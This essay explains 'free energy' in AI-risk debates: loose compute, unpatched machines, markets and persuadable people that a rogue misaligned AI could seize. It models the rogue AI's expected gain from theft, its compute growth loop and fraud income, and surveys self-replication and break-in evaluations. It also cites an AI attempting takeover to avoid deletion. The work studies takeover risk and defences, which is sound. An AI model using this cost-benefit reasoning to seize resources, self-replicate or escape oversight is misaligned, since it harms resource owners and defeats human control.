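# Free energy: loose resources that a misaligned AI could seize

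## What "free energy" means in arguments about AI takeover

In writing about AI risk, "free energy" is a metaphor for resources that a dangerous AI system could easily obtain and use to become more powerful. Examples include poorly guarded computing power, unfixed software flaws, untapped profit opportunities and people who are easily persuaded to help. Some writers think there is enough free energy for a hostile system that starts out weak to become powerful quickly. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), suggested in 2022 that earlier, well-behaved AI systems could use up these resources, leaving little for a later hostile one.

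A burglar who steals a poorly guarded server has to carry it out of the building and sell it as a used computer. A program that can run copies of itself can run another copy on the server, and that copy can immediately start earning money or looking for more servers. The owner may have secured the server only as well as the threat of burglary warrants, which could be far too little to keep out the program.

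A resource is *loose* when a capable agent can take it by giving up much less than it is worth, because its owner guards it weakly or nobody has taken it yet. Free energy is the total of the loose resources that a misaligned AI could use to grow, though one could dispute whether such different things can sensibly be added up.

### The AI systems in the argument

An *aligned* AI tries to do what the people responsible for it want, while a *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on categories of AI risk, distinguishes misalignment from malfunction (such as a hiring tool that discriminates) and from misuse (such as a criminal gang using AI for a cyberattack). The free-energy argument is about misalignment.

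A *controlled* AI is one that people watch and restrict well enough to get useful work out of it safely, whether or not it is aligned. The term is useful because developers may not know whether the AI they have built is aligned. A *rogue* AI is a misaligned one running outside the control of any person or organisation. Loose resources matter most to a rogue AI, because it can no longer count on the chips and electricity that its developer was paying for.

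Some misaligned programs could do little with a spare server. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the worrying kind by three properties. It has advanced capability, which means that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. It is capable of agentic planning, which means that it makes plans in pursuit of objectives and carries them out. It also has strategic awareness, which means that it understands reasonably well what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Because advanced capability requires superiority only at "some set of tasks", a system that was superb at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else might already be able to collect one kind of loose resource.

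*Takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity against its will. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the June 2022 post that contains his remark about free energy, Christiano saw a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems permanently disempower humans, who have little opportunity to resist. He also thought that once incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. Using up free energy could slow or block a misaligned AI on its way to great power, but on Christiano's view it would probably do little against one that already had that power.

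### From physics to markets

In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* gives the formula F = E − TS, where E is the system's energy, T its absolute temperature and S its entropy (roughly, how evenly the energy has spread out). If entropy rises and nothing else changes, free energy falls. For example, an engine can run on the temperature difference between a tank of hot water and a tank of cold water. Mixing the water preserves the total energy but removes the temperature difference, so the engine can no longer run.

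Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, carried the phrase over to economics in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book about when a person can expect to do better than the society around them. In the chapter "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy", he uses "free energy" to mean easy gain that nobody has taken. If traders can predict that a share will rise, they buy it until the price has risen and the opportunity is gone. Yudkowsky compares them to hungry organisms that eat whatever free energy they find, so that none is left in equilibrium.

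In this usage, a wrong price counts as free energy only if someone can profit from it. Houses in a booming town may be overpriced, but an investor who sees this cannot profit because there is no practical way to bet against a particular house. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable. He gives an example from the 2016 American presidential election, when Hillary Clinton's implied chance of winning was 60% on the prediction market PredictIt and 80% on the larger market Betfair. In principle, someone could have bought Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Trump for 20 cents on Betfair, then collected a dollar whichever of them won, a return of 25%. But PredictIt charged 10% on profits and 5% on withdrawals and capped each bet at $850, and income tax would have reduced the gain further. Yudkowsky considered buying only the Clinton shares, calculated an expected gain of not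 much more than $30, and decided not to bet.

The AI argument also depends on two other ideas in the chapter. The first is that efficiency is relative to a particular agent. Stock prices are efficient relative to an ordinary investor, who cannot predict them, but no economist claims that they are efficient relative to a superintelligence. A more capable agent could therefore find free energy in a market where every human trader believes none is left. An agent that ignores the law might find even more, since regulation and tax were part of what kept Yudkowsky from his 25%. The second idea is that free energy can include more than money. Yudkowsky imagines a cheap lighting treatment that would relieve winter depression in millions of Americans but that nobody sells. A sceptic would reply that this supposes a huge quantity of "metaphorical free energy" which society has left untouched, and that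 someone would surely have used it by now. If the phrase can cover neglected medical treatments, it can easily be extended to neglected server security.

### The pivotal act

Christiano mentioned free energy while making an argument about how the first people to build a powerful aligned AI would have to use that AI.

Aligning one AI does not stop another laboratory from building a misaligned one. Yudkowsky's answer is the *pivotal act*, a single decisive action, carried out with an aligned AI, that prevents others from building a dangerous one. The stock example, which *AI regulation may be more important than AI* repeats, is melting all the GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. *Practically a Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the debate, quotes his reason for thinking that the act needs superintelligence: if it did not, people could do it now, and he knows of no act within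 human reach that would work. In *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 post that Christiano was answering, Yudkowsky asks only for a powerful system that could carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a tolerable chance of not killing everybody, rather than for perfect alignment. He thinks even this is more than the field is on course to achieve.

"Pivotal act" has a stricter definition than its users often realise. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry says that by late 2021 researchers were using it for good events that "upset the current gameboard" by settling a win or drastically raising the chance of one. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the term spread in 2020 and with the release of a series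 of conversations held in 2021, including one between Ngo and Yudkowsky that September. Its author suspects that most people picked the term up from context and never read the definition.

Arbital uses a deck of cards to explain what makes an event pivotal. Red aces are superintelligences that turn out well, black aces are superintelligences that turn out badly, and the many other cards are lesser AI systems. Dealing continues until an ace appears or a special card stops the game. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Arbital considers a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would continue as before. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be pivotal either.

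Arbital defines the term so strictly because almost any project can claim to affect the fate of the world slightly, and researchers looking for grants have every reason to make such claims. The drawback is that the definition directs attention away from small improvements, however many of them there are. A commenter under the LessWrong post made a similar complaint, that the term artificially divides the range of possible actions and nudges people towards heroic ones, which is mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer.

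### Christiano's alternative

In the fifth of his listed disagreements, Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, so that later systems are less likely to be misaligned; by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, which would presumably make governments and companies more ready to act; and by consuming "the 'free energy' that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively". No single action has to be decisive, so in the terms of Arbital's card game, he is betting on many one-percent cards.

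He also objected to the alternative on political grounds. Many of the pivotal acts under discussion require an AI company to gain overwhelming hard power and then use it for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. A company that uses its AI's labour to fix other people's software does not pose this threat. *AI regulation may be more important than AI* also starts from the observation that the laboratories do not appear to be planning a pivotal act, but concludes instead that the world needs global regulation of hardware and data.

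In the comments under his post, Christiano gave examples of how aligned AI systems could consume free energy. They could take jobs that unaligned systems might otherwise have done. They could make computers very hard to hack, preferably by improving the defences. In the worst case, he added, it would be enough for an aligned AI to compromise any vulnerable machine before another system did. They could also improve the technology of armies and police forces, so that a misaligned AI would have no significant advantage over them.

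Some of these examples *claim* a resource, meaning that someone takes or uses it first so that a later system cannot have it, as when a job is filled. Others *close* it by removing the weakness that made it easy to take, as when a software flaw is repaired. In the worst case for computer security, well-meaning AI systems would claim machines by breaking into them without the owners' permission. This is an uncomfortable prospect, and the closest example in Christiano's list to Yudkowsky's hungry organisms. Military technology fits less well, because a better-equipped army changes a misaligned AI's chances in a fight but doesn't use up anything the AI could have taken.

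All of this requires a period when AI systems are already good at such work but cannot yet overpower everyone. Christiano expects such a period. Yudkowsky's scenarios often feature an AI that defeats humanity with molecular nanotechnology, and Christiano replied that by the time any system could do that, earlier ones would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. Yudkowsky expects capabilities to jump sharply, which may leave no time to use up the free energy. The length of the period probably matters most, and Christiano's view of it is less reassuring than his conclusion might suggest. He thinks the world will more likely take years than decades to go from AI having a large impact to being transformed beyond recognition, with a real chance that it takes only months, which would be very little time to secure the world's computers.

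He used the phrase in only part of one sentence, in a list that he introduced as "mostly stated without argument", and he put it in quotation marks without defining it. He didn't estimate how much free energy there is or how fast anyone could consume it. A commenter liked the general aim and added the stock market to the list, because an unaligned AI can make less money from a more efficient market. The commenter also worried, among other things, that an intelligent attacker would target the weakest point.

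### Four kinds of loose resource

Between them, the post and its comments touch on most of what people now mean by free energy, which falls into four kinds.

- **Unsecured computing power** is hardware on which a rogue AI could run more copies of itself without paying for it.
- **Unpatched systems** are computers and other devices whose software flaws would let an intruder reach the data, money or machinery behind them.
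- **Exploitable markets and unfilled jobs** are sources of income, some of them perfectly legal, that are open to anyone able to trade or work better than the people already there.
- **Persuadable people** are those whose money, labour or authority an AI could obtain by winning their trust.

Christiano's examples don't include persuasion. Elsewhere in the post, he disputes what he takes to be Yudkowsky's view that an AI able to perform a pivotal act would also be very good at manipulating humans. Christiano thought superhuman persuasion and superhuman research could arrive in either order, and expected "very weakly" that AI systems would have a comparative advantage in research.

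## What makes a resource loose, and whether the idea is coherent

Anyone who wants to argue about how much free energy there is needs an exact way to tell which resources are loose. A resource counts as loose if it passes four tests:

1. It is useful to the taker.
2. It costs the taker less than it is worth.
3. No rival of similar ability has taken it.
4. Earlier action could remove it.

These conditions rule out many resources. An unlocked barn full of hay is no use to an AI that needs chips unless it can sell the hay. A bank vault is too hard to rob. If a criminal gang has already broken into an unpatched server and shut everyone else out, a rogue AI would have to fight the gang for it. A physics textbook might be very valuable to a misaligned AI, but an aligned AI can't use it up by reading it first.

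The requirement that earlier action could remove the resource is slightly odd, because it doesn't affect what the AI gains. Christiano included it because he was proposing a course of action. Someone who only wanted to forecast an AI's growth could drop it.

Resources vary in how much effort they take to seize. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky says that the question to ask about outperforming some part of society is "How much work?" rather than "Can it be done?" The same applies to theft, because a sufficiently determined thief could probably get into any vault eventually. A useful definition of a loose resource therefore has to account for how much effort it takes to seize.

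### How much a resource is worth taking

A simple formula captures most of it:

expected gain = pV − c − qL

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is what the resource is worth to the taker, c is what the taker gives up by trying, whether or not the attempt works, q is the chance that somebody detects the attempt, and L is what the taker loses if that happens. Somebody may detect even a successful attempt, so p and q need not add up to 100%.

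The numbers below are invented. For the mispriced asset, c includes research, fees and the expected losses on trades that go wrong. Detection means a broker becomes suspicious and freezes the account. The server's value is what an AI would otherwise pay to rent the same computing power for a year.

| | p | V | c | q | L | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded vault | 2% | $10,000,000 | $150,000 | 90% | $5,000,000 | −$4,450,000 |
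| Mispriced asset | 70% | $40,000 | $22,000 | 10% | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Forgotten server | 90% | $6,000 | $50 | 5% | $10,000 | $4,850 |

The vault holds by far the most money but is the worst target. The asset and the server bring in similar amounts, but the server is much looser. The expected takings, pV, divided by the expected outlay, c + qL, are nearly $10 per dollar for the server, $1.17 for the asset and 4 cents for the vault. An AI with only a few hundred dollars could afford to take the server but not to make the asset trade.

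The server looks less attractive to an AI that wants a thousand of them. If each attempt carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance of being detected at least once passes 50% at the fourteenth server. If one discovery leads investigators to all the others, L becomes the value of everything the AI has taken so far, rather than $10,000.

L also depends on what the AI has to lose. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a system which cares about its own survival and expects its developer to delete it has reason to attempt a takeover even if it is unlikely to succeed. Setting L to zero turns the vault's expected loss of $4.45 million into an expected gain of $50,000, so the same guards no longer deter the AI.

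Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a similar framework in an essay that asks when going rogue would be rational from an AI's point of view. His example is an employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system. She gives herself a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. The formula can include her odds, her pay-out and her fear of prison, but it has no obvious place for her dislike of lying and stealing or her happiness with the job she already has, both of which Carlsmith includes. An estimate of risk therefore needs to cover motive as well as the opportunity that the formula measures, because a very loose resource can stay where it is if the AI systems able to take it have no wish to.

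### Is it anything like energy?

Loose resources have no obvious common unit, whereas physicists measure free energy in joules and agree on how much a given process uses, such as boiling a particular cup of water. A thermodynamics teacher writing in Washington State University's *Social Efficiencies* (2018) stresses to students that the change in free energy is the same whatever reference point they choose. The value of a loose resource can depend on who seizes it. A server worth $6,000 to an AI might be worth $200 to a burglar, and there is no obvious exchange rate between the server and a gullible accountant's trust. A sceptic could add that energy is conserved, while nobody supposes that the world contains a fixed quantity of exploitable weakness.

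The point about conservation rests on a mistake, because physics doesn't conserve *free* energy. Ribbonfarm's *MJD 59,169* (2020) uses the example of a heavy ball, which loses some at each bounce until it lies still. Christiano's proposal needs a supply that can run out, so the metaphor fits in that respect. It fits less well after the supply has run out, because the ball stays on the floor while software companies keep releasing programs with new flaws, so somebody who uses up the loose resources this year may have to do it again next year.

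The point about units is harder to answer. One could convert everything into dollars, but the exchange rates would differ from taker to taker, and for trust they would be guesswork. Some comparisons don't need a common unit. If engineers repair half of the world's unpatched servers and nothing else changes, free energy falls in any unit. If servers become safer while people become easier to fool, there may be no fact about whether the total has risen or fallen. So talk of more or less free energy is meaningful in the easy cases, but nobody should take a single figure for the whole world seriously.

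### Most of it has owners

Some "free" resources are available for anyone to take, such as a trading profit that no one has noticed. But most unpatched servers belong to a hospital or a company, and a persuadable person's savings belong to that person. Calling these resources free or unclaimed obscures the fact that taking them is theft.

This is a fair complaint about the word, and "weakly held" would be more accurate. But it barely affects the argument, because an AI that ignores the law cares about ownership only as far as somebody enforces it, and the formula already includes enforcement in p, q and L.

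Ownership does affect how long the taker can keep what it takes. Suppose the server's owner doesn't repair the flaw that let the AI in, but starts checking every machine once a month and removing intruders. The server is then worth $500 to the AI instead of $6,000. Even if the chance of serious trouble stays at 5%, the AI's expected gain of $4,850 becomes an expected loss of $100, so the server is no longer a loose resource.

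It also matters for what an aligned AI may do. Anyone can correct a mispriced share by trading it, but an outsider who wants to secure a hospital's server must get the hospital's permission or break in, as in Christiano's worst case.

### A more capable AI sees more

If finding a certain flaw takes one AI $20,000 worth of work and a more capable AI $50 worth, the $6,000 server behind the flaw is loose only to the more capable one. Suppose aligned systems spend years taking the loose resources and closing the flaws they can find. Only a more capable system could exploit what remains, and the system that Christiano's readers worry about may well be more capable. This is the most serious objection to his proposal of those considered here.

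The idea is still coherent if the amount of free energy depends on who is trying to seize it, just as a jar on a high shelf can be within a mother's reach but out of her child's. The argument then depends on how much more capable the misaligned AI is than the aligned systems that came before it. If the difference is small, it finds little that they missed, but if capabilities jump, as Yudkowsky expects, their work may barely hinder it.

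Carlsmith broadly agrees with Christiano. He argues that even in a fairly fast transition, many somewhat weaker AI systems will have changed the world before the first superintelligent AI arrives, partly through work on computer security. He also thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that in an extremely rapid transition the first superintelligent AI could dominate everyone else.

Some ways of keeping a resource from being seized work however clever the taker is. Patching the known flaws in a forgotten server won't stop an intruder who can find another flaw, but unplugging and recycling the server will stop any intruder. This is a reason to have fewer forgotten servers as well as better-defended ones.

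### Explaining growth after the fact

It is lazy to infer that free energy was present because an AI grew quickly, or absent because it failed to grow. "Free energy" then just means whatever the AI grew on, and the claim that an AI needs free energy to grow is true by definition.

Yudkowsky warned about a similar habit in *Living in an Inadequate World*. He says that someone who sees broken systems everywhere might as well be blind. His remedy is to work out what else an explanation implies and check whether it's true. For example, American babies were once dying of liver damage while Omegaven, a product that could help them, was illegal to sell across state lines. If the explanation were that parents don't care very much about newborns, as a cynic might propose, few parents would have made extraordinary efforts to get Omegaven. But some drove for hours every month to buy it from Boston Children's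 Hospital, so the cynical explanation fails.

The same discipline would keep the idea of free energy from being circular. Before anyone tries to take the resources, an investigator estimates p, V, c, q and L for a given class of resource and a specified level of ability. Security testers, or AI agents working with the owners' permission, then try to take a sample to check whether the estimates were accurate. The investigator has to estimate all five quantities. Yudkowsky describes a "Free Energy Fallacy", in which people suppose they can win merely by doing better on the one dimension they care about. Counting every unpatched server in the world as worth seizing would repeat the mistake, since many will be slow, closely watched or difficult to use.

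This works only for systems that exist. No one can yet use a superintelligence to test estimates of what one could take, so any inventory of free energy is a lower bound for more capable systems, and the size of the gap is unknown.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

Talk of "free energy" can involve either of two claims. The *weak thesis* is that fewer loose resources would slow a misaligned AI. The *strong thesis* is that without loose resources it could not grow explosively or take over. Christiano's proposal in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* requires only the weak thesis and the assumption that the slowdown would be long enough to matter, but readers could easily take his phrase "grow explosively" to imply the strong thesis.

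The weak thesis could be false, even though it sounds obvious. To test it, researchers could build a simulated economy, tell AI agents to acquire as much computing power as they can, and vary the number of unpatched machines. If the agents' computing power grew as fast with few unpatched machines as with many, that would be evidence against the thesis. This could happen in at least two ways. The agents might switch to earning money and renting chips with little delay, or even the reduced number of unpatched machines might be more than they could use.

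The weak thesis also leaves open whether anyone could achieve the reduction. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is pessimistic about using well-behaved AI systems for defence, partly because he expects that people won't trust them enough to let them do what is necessary.

The strong thesis would be false if even one AI grew explosively, or took over, using resources for which it or its backers had paid full price. One candidate is UberTool, an imaginary company in the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Its costs fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries without hacking or deceiving anyone. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the profits in those industries were loose relative to UberTool. This may be right by the four tests, since earlier AI systems could have driven those profits down. But if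 every advantage in skill turns the rest of the economy into free energy, the strong thesis is close to the trivial claim that an AI needs resources to grow.

An AI that improves itself inside its developer's data centre is a clearer counterexample. The developer bought the chips at the market price and willingly lets the AI use them, so the AI has taken nothing. If that route can lead to explosive growth, and none of the arguments about loose resources rules it out, then the strong thesis is false. The weak thesis would still hold, but mainly as a claim about rogue systems that have lost their developer's support.

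### Global vulnerability and overhang

Two other concepts in writing about AI risk overlap with free energy. Carlsmith defines a *global vulnerability condition* as one in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, because active efforts to restrict their options succeed, or both. He contrasts this with local vulnerability, in which, for example, developers are vulnerable to an AI that could manipulate its own training to protect its goals but couldn't escape or take over. He also asks whether an attempt to take power would be very likely to work or only have a fair chance, whether one AI could succeed alone, and whether several would have to coordinate.

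Vulnerability in this sense describes the whole relationship between people and their AI systems, while free energy is a stock of particular things, so a world can have one without the other. A world full of unpatched servers isn't globally vulnerable if no AI is good enough to exploit them. The more worrying case is a world with very little free energy that is still extremely vulnerable. This could happen if AI systems that appear aligned had filled the jobs, traded away the market errors and taken over the defence of the world's computers, as in Christiano's examples. A rogue AI from outside would find little to seize, but humanity would now depend on the systems doing that work. Carlsmith makes the related point that his hope of avoiding a single dominant AI depends on there being other powerful ones, which makes vulnerability to many AI systems harder to avoid. If developers trained them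 all in similar ways, they might also all be misaligned.

*Overhang* is closer in meaning. *On Overhangs and Technological Change* uses it for a resource that has built up far beyond what some new process needs, so that the process runs very fast once it begins. In its example, medieval Eurasia was full of people, horses and land, and the Golden Horde could sweep across it once stirrups, compound bows and a desire for conquest were added. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the AI version, in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software, so there could be a large number of these systems as soon as there is one.

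People also use the word "overhang" loosely. One commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* uses it to mean several things, including that small groups far from the leading laboratories might make breakthroughs, that developers would quickly find ways to run a new capability on much less hardware, and that researchers may have missed easy improvements. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* criticizes people who invoke overhangs in debates about pausing AI development for often failing to say whether they think a pause would do harm or would only help less than expected. This is much like the confusion between the weak and strong theses. Historical precedents may also be scarce. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for cases outside AI like the feared hardware overhang and summed up his answer as "No".

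An overhang can produce free energy. When a new capability lets an AI use old servers that were useless to it before, a supply that nobody worried about becomes loose very quickly. But an overhang can also be well guarded. If chips piled up in a secure warehouse during a five-year pause in AI development, their owner would have an overhang that a rogue AI couldn't get. Conversely, a loose resource need not be part of an overhang, since it can be scarce and long familiar. The concept of free energy adds to these older ideas a focus on how hard a resource is for a particular agent to get, and the possibility that someone with better intentions could take it first.

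## How seized resources could turn into growth

A single stolen server would do little for a rogue AI, but the fear is that the AI could use it to get a second, use the two to get four, and keep going. In this *growth loop*, computing power runs copies of the AI, the copies do work, the work brings in money or access to other people's machines, and the money or access brings more computing power.

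The growth can be measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centres, so a chip that works half as fast counts as half. The unit allows very different machines to be compared, though it can overstate how useful slow ones are. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment in which 15 cheap Android TV boxes ran one AI model between them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives their combined speed as 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. Anthropic estimated that two million such devices would provide about 40 H100-equivalents, or one for every 50,000 boxes. Forty actual H100s would still be more useful for most purposes, because no copy of a model running on the boxes could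 do anything quickly.

### What can slow the loop

Running copies takes memory as well as speed. GLM-5.2, an openly available model that Anthropic also tested, has 744 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) and takes up more than a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs about 13 of them. Smaller models fit on a single chip but tend to be less capable. A rogue AI that can't shrink itself without losing its skills has to run on large machines, which someone is probably monitoring.

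The copies then have to finish useful work without supervision. A copy that gets stuck partway through a job earns nothing and still occupies its chip. Extra copies help more with some jobs than others. A thousand copies can write to a thousand fraud victims at once, but they may not finish one piece of research a thousand times faster.

Even successful copies run into diminishing returns. The first few take the best opportunities, leaving later ones with warier victims or less valuable machines. If income per copy falls far enough, another copy won't cover the cost of the chip it runs on.

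Turning money into chips is harder for a program than for a person. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, notes that renting a server usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. An AI that breaks into servers avoids both requirements, but the owner may remove it. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on AI risk, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an environment already built to run powerful models. An AI company's own servers are such an environment, and an AI that spread through them could avoid most of the obstacles above.

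### Two conditions

Suppose each H100-equivalent that a rogue AI holds brings in b more per month, through purchase or seizure, and that the AI loses a fraction d of its holdings per month, because owners clean their machines or the police shut accounts. Its resources then grow at the rate

g = b − d

The average unit survives for 1/d months, so over its lifetime it brings in b/d others. Growth requires b/d to exceed one, so that each unit brings in more than one new unit on average before the AI loses it. The same condition decides whether an epidemic spreads. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a version of this condition in Anthropic's warning that a network of hijacked devices could keep growing if each infected enough others.

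The ratio b/d determines whether the AI grows but not how fast. If each unit brings in two others over an average life of five months, the total doubles about every three and a half months. With the same ratio but an average life of 50 months, doubling takes almost three years. Defenders can slow an AI down by making new machines harder to get or by finding the stolen ones sooner.

A fleet of rented chips can grow only if the AI's copies earn more than the rent after other expenses. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, or $1,460 a month. If the copies on it earn $2,000 a month after other expenses, next month the AI can rent 1.37 chips for every one it has now, and at that rate its fleet doubles in about ten weeks. If they earn $1,400, the fleet shrinks because they are bringing in money but not enough to cover the rent. A stolen chip has no rent, so almost any income from it can go towards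 expansion until somebody notices the theft.

Growing is not enough to make a rogue AI matter. Other people's computing power is growing too, and some of it runs the systems that would defend against the AI. If rogue resources start at r₀ and grow at rate g_r, while the rest of the world's start at w₀ and grow at g_w, the ratio between them after time t is

r(t)/w(t) = (r₀/w₀) × exp((g_r − g_w)t)

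The exponent contains only the difference between the growth rates. If a rogue AI doubles its resources every year while the rest of the world doubles its own every eight months, the AI's resources shrink relative to the world's, even if their growth alarms the people whose servers it is on.

### A worked case

Suppose a rogue AI has 200 H100-equivalents and everyone else has 20 million, a ratio of 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that the AI's resources double every 2 months and everyone else's double every 8 months. These figures are made up to illustrate the formula.

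The rogue AI's compute grows at g_r = ln 2/2 ≈ 0.347 per month and the rest of the world's at g_w = ln 2/8 ≈ 0.087, so the ratio between them doubles every ln 2/0.260 ≈ 2.7 months. Raising that ratio a thousandfold, from 1:100,000 to 1:100, takes ten doublings, or about 27 months. By then the rogue AI has 2 million H100-equivalents and everyone else has 200 million. If both growth rates stayed the same, the AI would match the rest of the world in another 18 months.

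Early growth would look undramatic. After a year the ratio would still be only about 1 to 4,400, and a government with other problems might reasonably leave it alone.

Now suppose that the supply of loose resources is limited, so that the AI can never hold more than 0.1% of the world total. A common way to model such a limit is to multiply the growth rate of the ratio by (1 − s/K), where s is the AI's current share and K is the cap. The cap has almost no effect on growth while s is tiny, but growth slows as good targets run out. The AI reaches half of the cap after about 18 months and nine-tenths of it after 26. At 27 months, when the AI without a cap has reached a ratio of 1 to 100, this one has reached about 1 to 1,100 and has almost stopped gaining on the rest of the world, so from then on it can grow only about as fast as the world does.

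Christiano's proposal to consume free energy would lower this cap. If aligned systems claim or close off half of the loose supply in advance, the AI levels off at half the size. They might also slow its growth, because each new machine is harder to seize once the easiest targets are gone. The table compares these effects with the effect of catching the AI when it is smaller.

| Change to the basic case | Ratio doubles every | Ratio reaches 1 to 100 after |
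|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 months | 27 months |
| AI starts with a tenth as much | 2.7 months | 35 months |
| AI's resources double every 4 months | 8 months | 80 months |
| AI's resources double every 8 months | never | never |
| Loose supply capped at 0.1% of the total | 2.7 months, then ever more slowly | never |

Halving the AI's growth rate delays it by more than four years, while shrinking its starting resources by 90% delays it by less than nine months. Halving the rate has this effect because the world's growth then cancels half of the AI's growth instead of a quarter. Small delays at every step of the loop could therefore help more than they seem to.

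The cap is the least certain part of the model because it holds only if the AI can't use loose resources to get others that aren't loose. An AI with 0.1% of the world's computing power might earn enough through lawful work to rent chips at full price, or it might do research that lets it easily take better-guarded machines. In either case, the cap would rise as the AI approached it.

### METR's estimate

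*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published in November 2024 for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, is the main attempt to quantify the loop. In its scenario, a capable model gets loose, for example because somebody steals its weights or releases them openly. Rogue copies then make money, acquire chips and multiply. They spread across hidden clusters of machines so the authorities can't shut them all down, and eventually they use their numbers to do large-scale damage.

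METR considered whether rogue AIs could earn income through business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment. If they captured 5% of this market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

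At the $2 an hour assumed above, an income of $200 million a year would rent about 11,000 H100s around the clock, or roughly 1 in 1,750 of the 20 million chips in the worked case. This is far more than the 200 that the AI started with there, but the income from a fixed share of a fraud market does not compound. To rent twice as many chips, the AI would need twice the share. To rent 200,000, or 1 chip in 100, it would need $3.5 billion a year, which is most of the market if 5% of it is worth $200 million. A rogue AI could use fraud to get started, but it would need another source of growth to reach that level.

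The assumed 5% also depends on how much competition rogue AIs would face. Human criminals can use AI too, and they have bank accounts and accomplices. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, worries more about human attackers than about AI systems roaming the internet. If human attackers had equally good models, rogue AIs might have to compete hard for any share.

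METR later gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats. There is a good case for this even if the numbers are right. A large population of rogue copies isn't yet a catastrophe, and a model that can build such a population could probably also do serious harm inside the company that made it, where it would already have chips and access.

### What replication tests have found since

When METR published its threat model, evaluators had mostly tested the parts of self-replication separately. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole task and found that 11 of 32 AI systems could set up a working copy of themselves, including some with as few as 14 billion parameters. Earlier evaluations had concluded that models lacked the planning ability and persistence to complete even some of the subtasks. But the new result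 concerns only the first step of the loop, because an AI that copies itself where it already has permission to run acquires no new resources.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, added a break-in to the self-replication task. Models had to find a weakness in another computer, get in, transfer the necessary files and start a working copy of themselves there. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian report on the study, gives success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The older Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, according to Albeu. Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on one high-end chip, also succeeded in 33%. In one demonstration, it spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers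 stopped it while the last copy was still working.

The 81% is a success rate for installing Qwen, because the weights of the Claude and GPT models aren't public and Palisade couldn't ask those models to install themselves. The copies of Qwen would be much worse at spreading than Claude. If each attempt by a copy succeeds a third of the time, the population grows only when copies make more than three attempts, on average, before their hosts' owners remove them. Nobody knows how many attempts they would get outside a laboratory.

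A misaligned AI would probably take over fewer machines in the real world than the models did in Palisade's test, because Palisade had planted weaknesses for them to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that even moderate monitoring could make the results far less scary. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new host would be very conspicuous. This is a strong objection to large models spreading through well-run companies, but a weaker one where nobody monitors the network, as in most homes.

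Anthropic's October 2026 study looked at household devices. GLM-5.2 spread a working AI model to all eight machines on a simplified test network in four trials out of five, and to seven in the other. Like Claude, it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, because the machines could not hold GLM-5.2 itself. The small Qwen3.5-9B could get itself running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from a hobbyist's circuit board to a data-centre chip, but GLM-5.2 was the only openly available model in the tests that could complete the whole sequence without help. Tom's Hardware rightly concludes that Anthropic has not shown a small model replicating on its own across household devices.

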